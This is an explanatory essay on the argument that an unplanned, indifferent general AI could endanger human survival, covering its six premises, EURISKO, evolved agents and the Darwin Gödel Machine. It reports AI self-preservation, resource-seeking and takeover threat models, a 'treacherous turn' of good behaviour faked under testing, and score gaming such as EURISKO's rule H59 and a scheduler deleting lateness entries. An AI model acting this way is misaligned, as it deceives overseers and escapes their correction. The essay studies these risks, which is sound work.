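# Accidentally created general AI and human survival: the argument from indifference and its critics

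## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers hold that a machine able to do most of the thinking people do could cause human extinction without hating anyone and without anyone planning it. They argue that people might build such a machine by accident, or build it deliberately but end up giving it goals nobody chose. It would not care about people by default. Whatever its goal, having more energy, material and computers would probably help, and so would staying in operation. People need much of the same energy and material, and they can switch the machine off, so a machine that didn't care about them would have a reason to take what they need and keep them from interfering. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about each of these steps.

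### Terms

*General AI*, or AGI, means an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Narrow AI does one kind of task; Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, gave chess and the quiz show Jeopardy as examples. A *superintelligence* is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue was not a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. He also excluded the scientific community, because nobody can hold a conversation with it, even though it achieves things no single person could.

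An *agent* is a system that chooses actions for what they will bring about. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot, and his argument applied whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win games of chess. Charging its battery is an *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, which it pursues only because a robot with a flat battery wins no games. These terms don't imply that the robot has feelings. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that we would not normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, yet they do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. In this literature, *intelligence* means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine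 could have a great deal of it without being wise.

An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent that scores every outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the chess robot is such an agent and gets one point per win. It would win all twenty games of a tournament if its battery worked, but the battery has an even chance of failing before the start. Stopping to charge would make it miss two games but cut the risk of failure to one in ten. The expected score is 16.2 points with charging and 10 without, so the robot charges.

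- Play at once: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10
- Charge first: 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 0 = 16.2

The robot charges. Its scoring contains nothing about batteries, and the subgoal comes out of the arithmetic anyway.

Engineers usually train a modern AI rather than write a goal into it by hand. One common method is *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score stands in for what the engineers want, but a system can sometimes score highly without doing what they want. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess. *Misalignment* is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers wanted it to pursue. *Designed regard* is concern for people that makers deliberately put into a system, by training or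 by any other method.

*Indifference* means giving human welfare no weight, for or against, which distinguishes this argument from films in which machines rise up against their makers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) treated resentful robots as science fiction. The danger they described is that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. Krakovna compares this to people destroying an animal habitat to get at natural resources, without necessarily having anything against the animals.

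Human misuse is another separate worry, in which a person uses a machine for a harmful aim and the machine works just as that person wants. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes both misuse, where builders make a superintelligence serve only themselves, and accident, where a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the superintelligence's goals. Only the accident belongs to the argument from indifference.

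### Where the argument came from

Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over people, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects these and other early cases. The British statistician I. J. Good brought the machines' goals into the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a machine good enough at design would design a better machine, and that the resulting "explosion" could end in utopia or in extermination. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he nevertheless held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good had also seen a problem with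 simply switching the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators and pick ones who would not mind losing their jobs.

The argument took its present shape in the 2000s. Bostrom's 2003 paper supplied the stock example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent much of the decade writing about how to build what he called Friendly AI. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless someone took care to counteract these tendencies. Bostrom's 2012 paper named two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, and *instrumental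 convergence* is that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. In 2014, Bostrom set out the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* and compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focusing on trained systems. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. His analogy is the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily but now leads people to buy Oreos.

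### Six premises

Writers cut the argument up in different ways. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counted three explicit premises in the 2025 book and two implicit ones, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares prove a fair bit less than they assert. A division into six keeps the main disputes apart:

1. A general AI could come about with its existence, its abilities or its goals unplanned.
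2. Concern for people would be absent from it unless someone put it there.
3. The system would have goals.
4. Most goals would give it reason to seek survival and resources.
5. Seeking them would harm people badly enough to threaten human survival.
6. The system would be able to prevail against people who tried to stop it.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so "the system" in premise 3 is the unplanned system from premise 1, which, by premise 2, lacks concern for people. If all six premises hold, an unplanned general AI would threaten human survival and people could not stop it.

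Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a path that makes premise 1 more concrete. In this scenario, researchers accumulate algorithms that work, much as natural selection accumulated useful mutations, and arrive at an intelligent program without any deep understanding of how the whole program works. They also believe, with equally little basis, that it will be friendly.

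Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it looks. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), responding to a list of claims from Yudkowsky, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Someone could agree with this and still reject premise 2, because concern for people might arise sometimes, or even usually, without anyone designing it.

Premise 5 requires harm on the scale of human extinction. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined superintelligent AIs that harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. An AI that only covered one desert in solar panels, or outbid a few factories for electricity, would hurt some people but leave the species alive.

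Premise 6 is easy to leave unstated, but without it people might win a conflict with machines. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, labels this premise "Superpower" in its reconstruction of the argument and defines it as the claim that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. A single general AI about as able as a person does not obviously meet that description, so anyone defending premise 6 has to appeal to superintelligence, large numbers of copies, or some other advantage.

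### Possible and likely

Premise 1, as worded, is about possibility: a general AI *could* arise unplanned. Premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 are claims about likelihood, because they concern what *would* happen. Premise 4 is a claim about proportion, that most of the goals an agent might have favour survival and resources. It supports a conclusion about what an actual machine would probably do only if the goals that arise in practice are typical of possible goals, and training might well favour unusual ones.

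Premise 2 is a claim about likelihood, but its best-known support, the orthogonality thesis, is a claim about possibility. Bostrom noted in 2012 that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and leaves open which are easy to build. He added that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about likelihood, but he gave little argument for it, and it concerns what a designer would find easy. If nobody designed the goals, their likelihood depends on what sort of goals the training tends to produce.

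Premises that are each possible may not be possible together. A tossed coin may land heads and may land tails, but it cannot do both. Even if all six premises could hold at once, the outcome would be only one of many conceivable disasters. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, with so much at stake, even a small chance of superintelligence arriving soon deserved serious thought. But saying that there is a small chance is still a claim about likelihood, and it needs an argument. The conclusion that people should *expect* the danger requires more, because each premise must be likely given the ones before it.

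Published versions of the argument differ in how strong their conclusions are. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher set out the argument of Bostrom's book in numbered steps, ending with the claim that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. The Karlsruhe reconstruction of the same book ends with the claim that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of a superintelligence explosion. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

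An obvious objection to Bostrom is that makers could test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well until human opposition no longer mattered, and then change course. He called this a treacherous turn. Danaher accepted that this was conceivable, but pointed out that if good behaviour can always be an act, no amount of testing could rule the danger out, and a dangerous AI might exist already. Even so, a long record of good behaviour ought to make it less probable that an AI is dangerous. Danaher thought Bostrom would probably say so if asked, but could not find this qualification in the chapter.

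### Multiplying the premises

Suppose someone assigns each of the six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then the product of those numbers. The figures below are invented.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unplanned general AI | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2. No concern for people | 0.7 | 0.56 |
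| 3. Goals | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 4. Reason to seek survival and resources | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 5. Harm that threatens survival | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 6. Ability to prevail | 0.5 | 0.12 |

A person with these numbers thinks each premise is at least as likely as not, but gives about a one in eight chance that all of them are true. Putting 0.9 in every row raises that chance to only 53 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities can also give too low a figure if the same doubt is counted twice. For example, someone might doubt premise 6 partly because a machine would have no motive to fight people. But the last row assumes that premises 3 to 5 are true, which gives the machine a motive, and that doubt has already been counted in the earlier rows.

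Another objection is that the sum covers only one route to extinction when there may be several. Krakovna argued along these lines against sceptics who dismiss the subject because they find an intelligence explosion (Good's runaway process of machines designing better machines) far-fetched. She would expect general AI to endanger humanity even if she knew such an explosion were impossible, and she listed six other sources of danger, including the pressure on companies and governments to build the most powerful system as fast as they can. Suppose a second route, a deliberate project whose makers try and fail to give their AI concern for people, has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − (0.88 × 0.90), or about 21 percent.

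It is generous to assume that the routes are independent, though. The deliberate project doesn't need premise 1, but it still needs something like premises 3 to 6. If no machine could prevail against people, both routes would fail. Some items on Krakovna's list, such as the tendency of AI systems to acquire resources, are steps that many routes share rather than new routes.

The philosopher Colin Allen made a related complaint in a reply that appeared with the 2012 reprint of Yudkowsky's chapter. He wrote that Yudkowsky asks readers to flash forward to a superhuman AI without any clue to how it came about, even though the risks may depend on its origin. An AI that grows out of self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one that grows out of military robots. If Allen is right, nobody can fill in the table until they have said what kind of machine they mean and how its makers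 came to build it.

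## What counts as creating general AI by accident

Premise 1 says that a general AI could come about with its existence, its abilities or its goals unplanned. Talk of creating AI "by accident" often runs these three together, and adds a fourth, harm that nobody meant the machine to do. Suppose a delivery firm trains a program to schedule its lorries. Four different things could be unplanned:

- **Existence.** The firm wanted a scheduler and got a program that can do most intellectual work, though nobody was trying to make a general AI.
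- **Ability.** The program turns out to write very persuasive letters, which nobody asked for. It may still be narrow in every other way.
- **Goal.** The firm wanted punctual deliveries, but training produced a program that pursues low figures in the lateness log, so it deletes entries.
- **Outcome.** The program pursues punctual deliveries, just as the firm wanted, and its lorries block the road to a hospital.

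A program with enough unplanned abilities would be a general AI that nobody planned, so unplanned existence is the extreme case of unplanned ability. Unplanned goals are a separate matter, because a firm could plan every skill its general AI has and still be wrong about what the AI pursues. Premise 1 leaves out unplanned outcomes, such as car crashes, which are too common to support the argument.

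An unplanned outcome can still be foreseeable. Someone who goes to bed with a pan of oil on a lit stove doesn't plan a fire, but anyone could have predicted it. A company could likewise warn the public that its system may end up with goals nobody chose, and those goals would still be unplanned.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause: someone's purpose, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system made to itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, took this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. Yampolskiy's scheme is about how the danger arose, not how the system did, so most of its "mistakes" are flaws in systems that people built on purpose. They include bugs, badly weighted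 scores and goals that disregard human safety. An AI that nobody planned to create fits best among the cases where a system arrives complete from an unknown source. Yampolskiy's examples include a signal from extraterrestrials and a search through the space of possible minds. He thought people were more likely to design or evolve an advanced AI than to obtain one this way, and he considered deliberately malevolent AI the most important problem.

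### Programs that search and agents that evolve

One search he mentions is a Levin search, which runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It finds a program that is *l* bits long and takes *t* steps to run and check after roughly 2^*l* × *t* steps. A computer that does 10^18 steps a second does about 3 × 10^25 in a year, or roughly 2^85. Even if a general AI could be run and checked in a single step, a year's search would find it only if the whole program fitted into about 85 bits, less than it takes to store the word "intelligence". Blind search could therefore produce a general AI in principle, but it is very unlikely to.

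A search that found general ability by accident would therefore need guidance, such as a score that rises as candidates improve. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built a guided search in EURISKO, a program he conceived in 1976. It stored concepts and rules of thumb as records, each with a "worth" of up to 1,000 (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). Because the rules were also records, a rule could modify other rules, including the rules for making rules.

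EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat had never played it. He entered 146 concepts by hand, and the program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human players brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the organisers then told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again.

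Lenat planned the program and wanted it to win, but he didn't plan the winning designs, which mostly exploited loopholes that the game's authors had not foreseen. One of EURISKO's own rules, H59, exploited a similar loophole in the program's scoring system. Whenever EURISKO came up with a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring favoured rules credited with good ideas, so H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited until he saw how it worked. Johnson described H59 as a rule that had in effect learned to cheat, though it didn't want anything. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it.

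EURISKO produced nothing close to a general AI. When Lenat let it edit the code that controlled its own running, the result was always bugs. He also went through its output about every 12 hours, deleting bad rules and rewarding ones he liked, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit for its tournament win. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg add, in a wiki entry on EURISKO, that someone had to enter many new concepts and starting rules for every new subject. A program that needs this much help is unlikely to become a general AI while running unattended. Modern coding agents that can edit their own software are a better test of whether that could happen.

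EURISKO had a score to improve, but the agents in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) have no reward. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute and elsewhere let them evolve in simulated worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with populations of more than 60,000. Each agent has a small neural network that turns what it senses into one of nine actions, such as moving forward, eating, attacking or reproducing. An agent that gathers enough resources can make a copy of itself, with small random changes to the copy's network. Agents that run short of resources die. The networks change only through these mutations.

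On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents without a compass wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass, which other agents needed to reproduce, stayed on land. In one such run the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a run with compasses, some agents began travelling inland for food and back to the water at around 150,000 steps. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable until the run ended at two million. Bejjani and colleagues ran each setting four times. In worlds at least 256 squares wide, agents with a compass learned to make these trips in every run. In smaller worlds they did so less reliably, and populations died out more often.

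The researchers also tested agents that could see nearby squares. These agents attacked fairly rarely but made about three kills for every four attacks. An agent that killed another could eat what its victim had been carrying. Blind agents in large worlds sometimes had high kill rates too, perhaps because they bunched together, so eyesight may not fully explain the sighted agents' kill rate.

Nobody programmed or rewarded the trips inland or the killing, so these were unplanned abilities. But the researchers chose to separate food from water, give agents an attack action and leave a dead agent's resources where it fell. It is less clear that the agents have goals. Agents that failed to find food left fewer descendants, so the agents came to act as if they sought it. Natural selection can produce selfish behaviour in this way without anyone choosing it.

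The experiment is weak evidence that a general AI could come into existence unplanned. The networks have only 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, doesn't see it as a new way to engineer AI in the near term, though he wonders what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird. If someone enlarged these worlds hoping to evolve a general AI and succeeded, they would have planned the AI's existence but not its goals.

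### A company that means to build general AI

Now suppose a company sets out to build a general AI and succeeds. It planned the system's existence and its general ability. Whether it also planned the system's goals depends on how it made the system, and the usual method is training:

1. Engineers write a program, the neural network, that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values.
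2. The engineers choose examples and a way of scoring the network's answers.
3. A computer runs the network on some examples, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would improve the score, and moves every weight a little in the better direction.
4. The computer repeats the third step until the score stops improving or the engineers stop the run.

The third step is called *gradient descent*. A very simple network might have a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input, and a single example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The error is (2*w* − 6)², and its slope is 4(2*w* − 6). If *w* starts at 1, the slope is −16. Moving *w* by a tenth of that in the opposite direction takes it to 2.6, and the next two steps take it to 2.92 and 2.984. It settles at 3, a value nobody set by hand.

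Anyone can see from that one weight that the network has learned to multiply by three, but it is much harder to see from trillions of weights what a system pursues. The score isn't enough to tell either. A more flexible network could get the same example right by adding four, and the engineers would notice only when they tried another number. Similarly, a system that tries to help people and one that tries to win their approval would get the same score if they gave the same answers in training. The two might behave differently later, when helping someone means telling them something unwelcome.

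Elmore says in *AI is found, not designed* that engineers craft the process that finds an AI mind, not the mind itself. She goes too far when she adds that they don't program AI at all. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, test the result, and train it again if they dislike it. All of this influences the system's goals, and much of it is planned. But the goals are still partly unplanned, because engineers can't write a goal directly into the weights and have no sure way to check which goal the training produced.

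### Is training like evolution?

Elmore, who has a PhD in evolutionary biology, thinks gradient descent and natural selection are basically the same process. Both improve something in small steps without looking ahead, and nobody writes the result. Soares's comparison with the human taste for sugar depends on this similarity.

Unlike evolution, which relies on random mutations, gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight. Engineers also choose what to score, and can inspect a half-trained system and change the scoring. Nobody guided human evolution this way. The comparison with evolution still supports the claim that a search *can* produce something with aims other than the one it selected for, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens when people supervise the search.

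The researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the comparison on other grounds. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was the standard example of a large language model, he broke the analogy into three parts: an automatic search finds a program, the search does most of the design work, and the program is a general AI without the search still running. Byrnes expected that general AI might well involve two of these but not all three.

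He preferred to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write. On this view, training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained system corresponds to an adult. Evolution drops out of the picture, because engineers do its job. Byrnes gave three main reasons:

- Engineers have not worked like evolution in the past. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but didn't breed aeroplanes, and people invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves.
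- If every candidate had to learn about the world from scratch, one trial could take weeks or months. Programmers wouldn't sit through enough trials for the search to do the designing. They would look at each result and improve the program themselves.
- A search can find a program that works but runs very slowly. For example, it might build a way of sorting lists out of matrix multiplications, when ordinary code would do the job much faster.

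Byrnes saw one possible exception, a search that produces a system with broad knowledge from the start and the ability to keep extending it unaided. GPT-3 partly fit this description. Byrnes doubted that the approach would lead all the way to general AI, partly because a system that already knows a lot has less need to learn during training, but he called this probably the weakest step in that part of his argument. The exception looks more plausible now than it did then, because the leading AI systems of 2026 descend from the same line of language models.

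Even if Byrnes is right, his argument mostly concerns whether a general AI's existence and abilities would be accidental. Engineers who write a learning algorithm in order to build a general AI intend it to exist, but Byrnes expected them to start with whatever reward was easy and obvious and then proceed by trial and error, so they would hardly have planned its goals. He also wrote that controlling what the system pursues would pose very difficult problems whether or not the evolution analogy held, and that he had no idea which case would be safer.

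### The objection from cost

An obvious objection to the idea of accidental general AI is that the work is too expensive and difficult to do by mistake. Elmore's picture of training explains the expense, because each training run searches through more possible settings than the last and so needs more data and larger data centres. The largest simulation at the Kempner Institute took about ten hours on one high-end chip, but a network with a trillion weights is at least 40 million times larger than any of the networks in that simulation.

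Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, make a more philosophical version of the objection. They distinguish two ways of unintentionally creating a general *agent*, which can act in many kinds of situation. In "spontaneous emergence", a specialised agent becomes general as a by-product of getting better at its task. In "accidental emergence", researchers build a general agent but believe it is specialised.

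Jebari and Lundborg argue that general AI cannot emerge spontaneously. An agent can learn new beliefs, but it can get new desires only from existing desires or outside influence. The game-playing program AlphaZero has a desire to get chess pieces into a winning position. This can produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but never a desire to make paperclips, however good at chess the program becomes. Jebari and Lundborg think accidental creation is unlikely, because only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build anything so sophisticated. They leave the full argument for another occasion.

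Their argument against spontaneous emergence covers only changes that come from inside the agent, and they accept that a programmer or natural selection could give an agent new desires. Training is also an outside influence. A company that trains one network on thousands of different tasks may well end up with a more general agent than it expected, and the AlphaZero example doesn't rule this out.

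In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) partly answer the point about cost. They observe that general AIs could be cheap to copy even if the first one was expensive, and that a conceptual breakthrough might let them run on far less hardware. If copies were cheap, many people could modify a system that someone else built deliberately, and one of them might change its goals by accident. Yampolskiy's classification would count this as a mistake after deployment. It doesn't explain how anyone could make the *first* general AI by mistake. A breakthrough that reduced hardware needs would weaken the objection more directly, but such a breakthrough is speculative.

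A company might also deliberately spend heavily on a larger model to get a better coding assistant, and discover afterwards that the model can do most intellectual work. Nobody planned for *this* model to be a general AI. This is the most believable way a general AI could be created without being planned. It is still far from a general AI that takes everyone by surprise, because the company knew it was making something more capable than its last model and may have been hoping for general AI eventually.

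Defenders of the argument can avoid most of these objections by dropping the claim that general AI will come into existence unplanned. Premise 1 requires only that its existence or its goals be unplanned, so unplanned goals are enough. Defenders can agree that general AI will be very expensive and take its makers years of work, and still say that nobody will have chosen its goals. The way training works supports this version much better than it supports the idea of a program unexpectedly becoming a general AI in a laboratory.

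Widening premise 1 to include deliberate projects with unplanned goals makes premise 2 harder to defend. If nobody knew they were making a general AI, it is easy to see why nobody gave it concern for people. A company that intends to make one will probably try to give it that concern, and it can test the system and retrain it. Defenders then have to show that these efforts would fail. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a general AI that nobody tried to build is 2 percent, and the chance that such a system would lack concern for people is 95 percent. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.95, or about 2 percent. Now suppose that widening premise 1 raises its probability to 90 percent, but premise 2 falls to 50 percent because the makers are trying to prevent that outcome. The product is 45 percent. The argument is much stronger overall, but most of the remaining doubt now concerns whether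 people can train a system to care about them.

The remaining claim is that developers could fail to control a general AI's goals, which applies to projects that everyone can see. The original claim, that people might build such a machine by accident, holds only in the weak sense that a company could reach general AI sooner than it meant to. The difference matters for prevention, because a decision not to build general AI would protect nobody if it could appear unplanned in any laboratory. But if it takes years of deliberate and expensive work, governments and companies can watch for that work and stop it, which is why Jebari and Lundborg count the prospect of limiting general agents as good news.

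## Whether an AI would improve itself without being told to

If a company creates general AI sooner than it intended, the machine will at first be about as capable as a person. Premise 6 requires the machine to prevail against everyone who tries to stop it, which it probably couldn't do at that level. It might succeed if it first made itself much more capable, by changing its own workings or building a better successor.

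In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an *intelligence explosion* in which this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successors could do the same.

Even if each machine can design a better one, the process may be slow. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes a year (nobody has an agreed way to measure this, so the numbers are only an illustration):

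- If every doubling takes a year, there are ten doublings in ten years.
- If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, there is no limit to the number of doublings that fit into two years.
- If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, there are only three doublings in ten years.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use the term hyperbolic growth for growth with ever shorter doubling times. They expect something to slow such growth long before it became infinite. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments, and factories would still need time to make better chips. The digital researchers would also need a reliable way to tell whether each change was an improvement.

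Good's reasoning also does not explain why a machine would improve itself. Omohundro supplied a motive. His website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), describes a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and can change every aspect of itself. Self-Aware Systems explains that if his chess robot could get at its source code, it would have a reason to improve its algorithms, because better algorithms win more games. For the same reason, it would study computer science and design better hardware for itself. This reasoning does not depend on chess, so it should apply to almost any goal.

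The strength of the reason depends on the circumstances. Suppose the robot wins 60 percent of its games and could win 80 percent after rewriting its software, but the rewrite would take as long as 100 games. With 1,000 games left, it can expect 720 wins if it does the rewrite and 600 if it doesn't. With 200 games left, the rewrite would cut its expected wins from 120 to 80. The rewrite increases expected wins only if more than 400 games remain, so a robot with a short task ahead has no reason to improve itself. Improvement would also frustrate some odd goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

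The calculation also assumes that the robot will still be trying to win at chess after the rewrite. The law professor Peter Salib doubts this, and he started from that doubt when he made the main argument against Omohundro's claim in 2024.

### Orders, choices and competition

A chess robot's software could get better in three ways. Its owner could tell it to rewrite its code and then check the result. The robot could rewrite its code unasked, because it had worked out that it would win more games. This is the only one of the three ways that requires the motive Omohundro described. Or thousands of owners could enter robots in a league and copy the winners' code, so that the robots improved year after year without any robot trying to improve or any owner planning where it would lead.

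Most of what AI researchers call self-improvement is something people set up. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list the main meanings of the term. The most modest is ordinary training, in which a model's weights change while people decide everything else. More ambitious forms include models that learn from their own answers, make up their own practice tasks or grade their own work, and systems that alter their own code. The most ambitious is a system that designs successively more capable versions of itself, which Weston and Foerster called a theoretical vision. They work at Meta and would rather see AI systems and human researchers improve AI together, which they think would be faster and safer than leaving it to the AI.

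Competition already gives each AI company a reason to use its current models to build the next ones, whatever it thinks of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues note that companies pay for the computing that lets their models reason at length for billions of users, which gives the companies good reason to reuse the results, for example as training data.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

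The best-known attempt to build a program that rewrites itself, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after an older idea, the Gödel machine. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, a Gödel machine would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would raise its expected score. Such proofs are not possible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding program or confuse it, and usually the only way to find out is to try. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with a test.

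Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. It then repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, but an agent's chance falls with the number of offspring it already has.
2. The parent looks through the records of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
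3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents gave themselves better tools, such as one for replacing a few lines instead of a whole file. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. These changes still helped when the researchers switched to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved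 one solved 59.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further improvements, as an intelligence explosion would require. When the original agent did all the rewriting, its offspring got better at first, but progress soon tapered off. Progress lasted longer when improved agents did the rewriting. Keeping an archive of earlier agents also helped. Two of the eventual winner's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse overall, because one bad change made later progress harder.

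People had fixed a great deal in advance:

- The language model stayed the same during the run, so the agents could improve how they used it but couldn't make it any more intelligent.
- The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or for keeping agents in the archive.
- The researchers chose the coding tasks, which decided what counted as an improvement.
- Each agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit.

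People also told these agents to improve. The experiment is good evidence that a program can usefully rewrite parts of itself, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a program would do so unasked. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of money. The researchers found no harmful behaviour, but they warned that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, the process could make misalignment worse with each generation.

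Some other systems leave less to people. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This is real progress, because Lenat got only bugs when he gave EURISKO similar freedom over the code that controlled its running. But people still built these newer systems to improve themselves.

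### How close AI is to improving itself

Genewein and colleagues set out four routes from general AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people:

- **Scaling.** People run more and faster copies of general AI, and train larger models. Chips give about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money each year, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing go about three times as far. Together that is roughly an elevenfold increase a year.
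- **New paradigms.** Someone finds a quite different way of building AI. Genewein and colleagues think this is close to impossible to forecast.
- **Collectives.** Many general AIs work together, as people do in a company, and achieve things that none of them could achieve alone. Someone might organise them deliberately, or a market for AI services might do so without a plan.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further.

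The routes can overlap, and only recursive improvement depends on AI contributing to its own development. Even there, "self" in "self-improvement" means only that the process feeds back into itself. AI might write better code for its successors, leave data and tools for them to learn from, or divide work so efficiently that it frees resources for more AI. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of this are already happening, with people involved, but they leave open whether the process would accelerate or gradually stop.

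In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out one such improvement from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours on high-end chips. The group measured their work against a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

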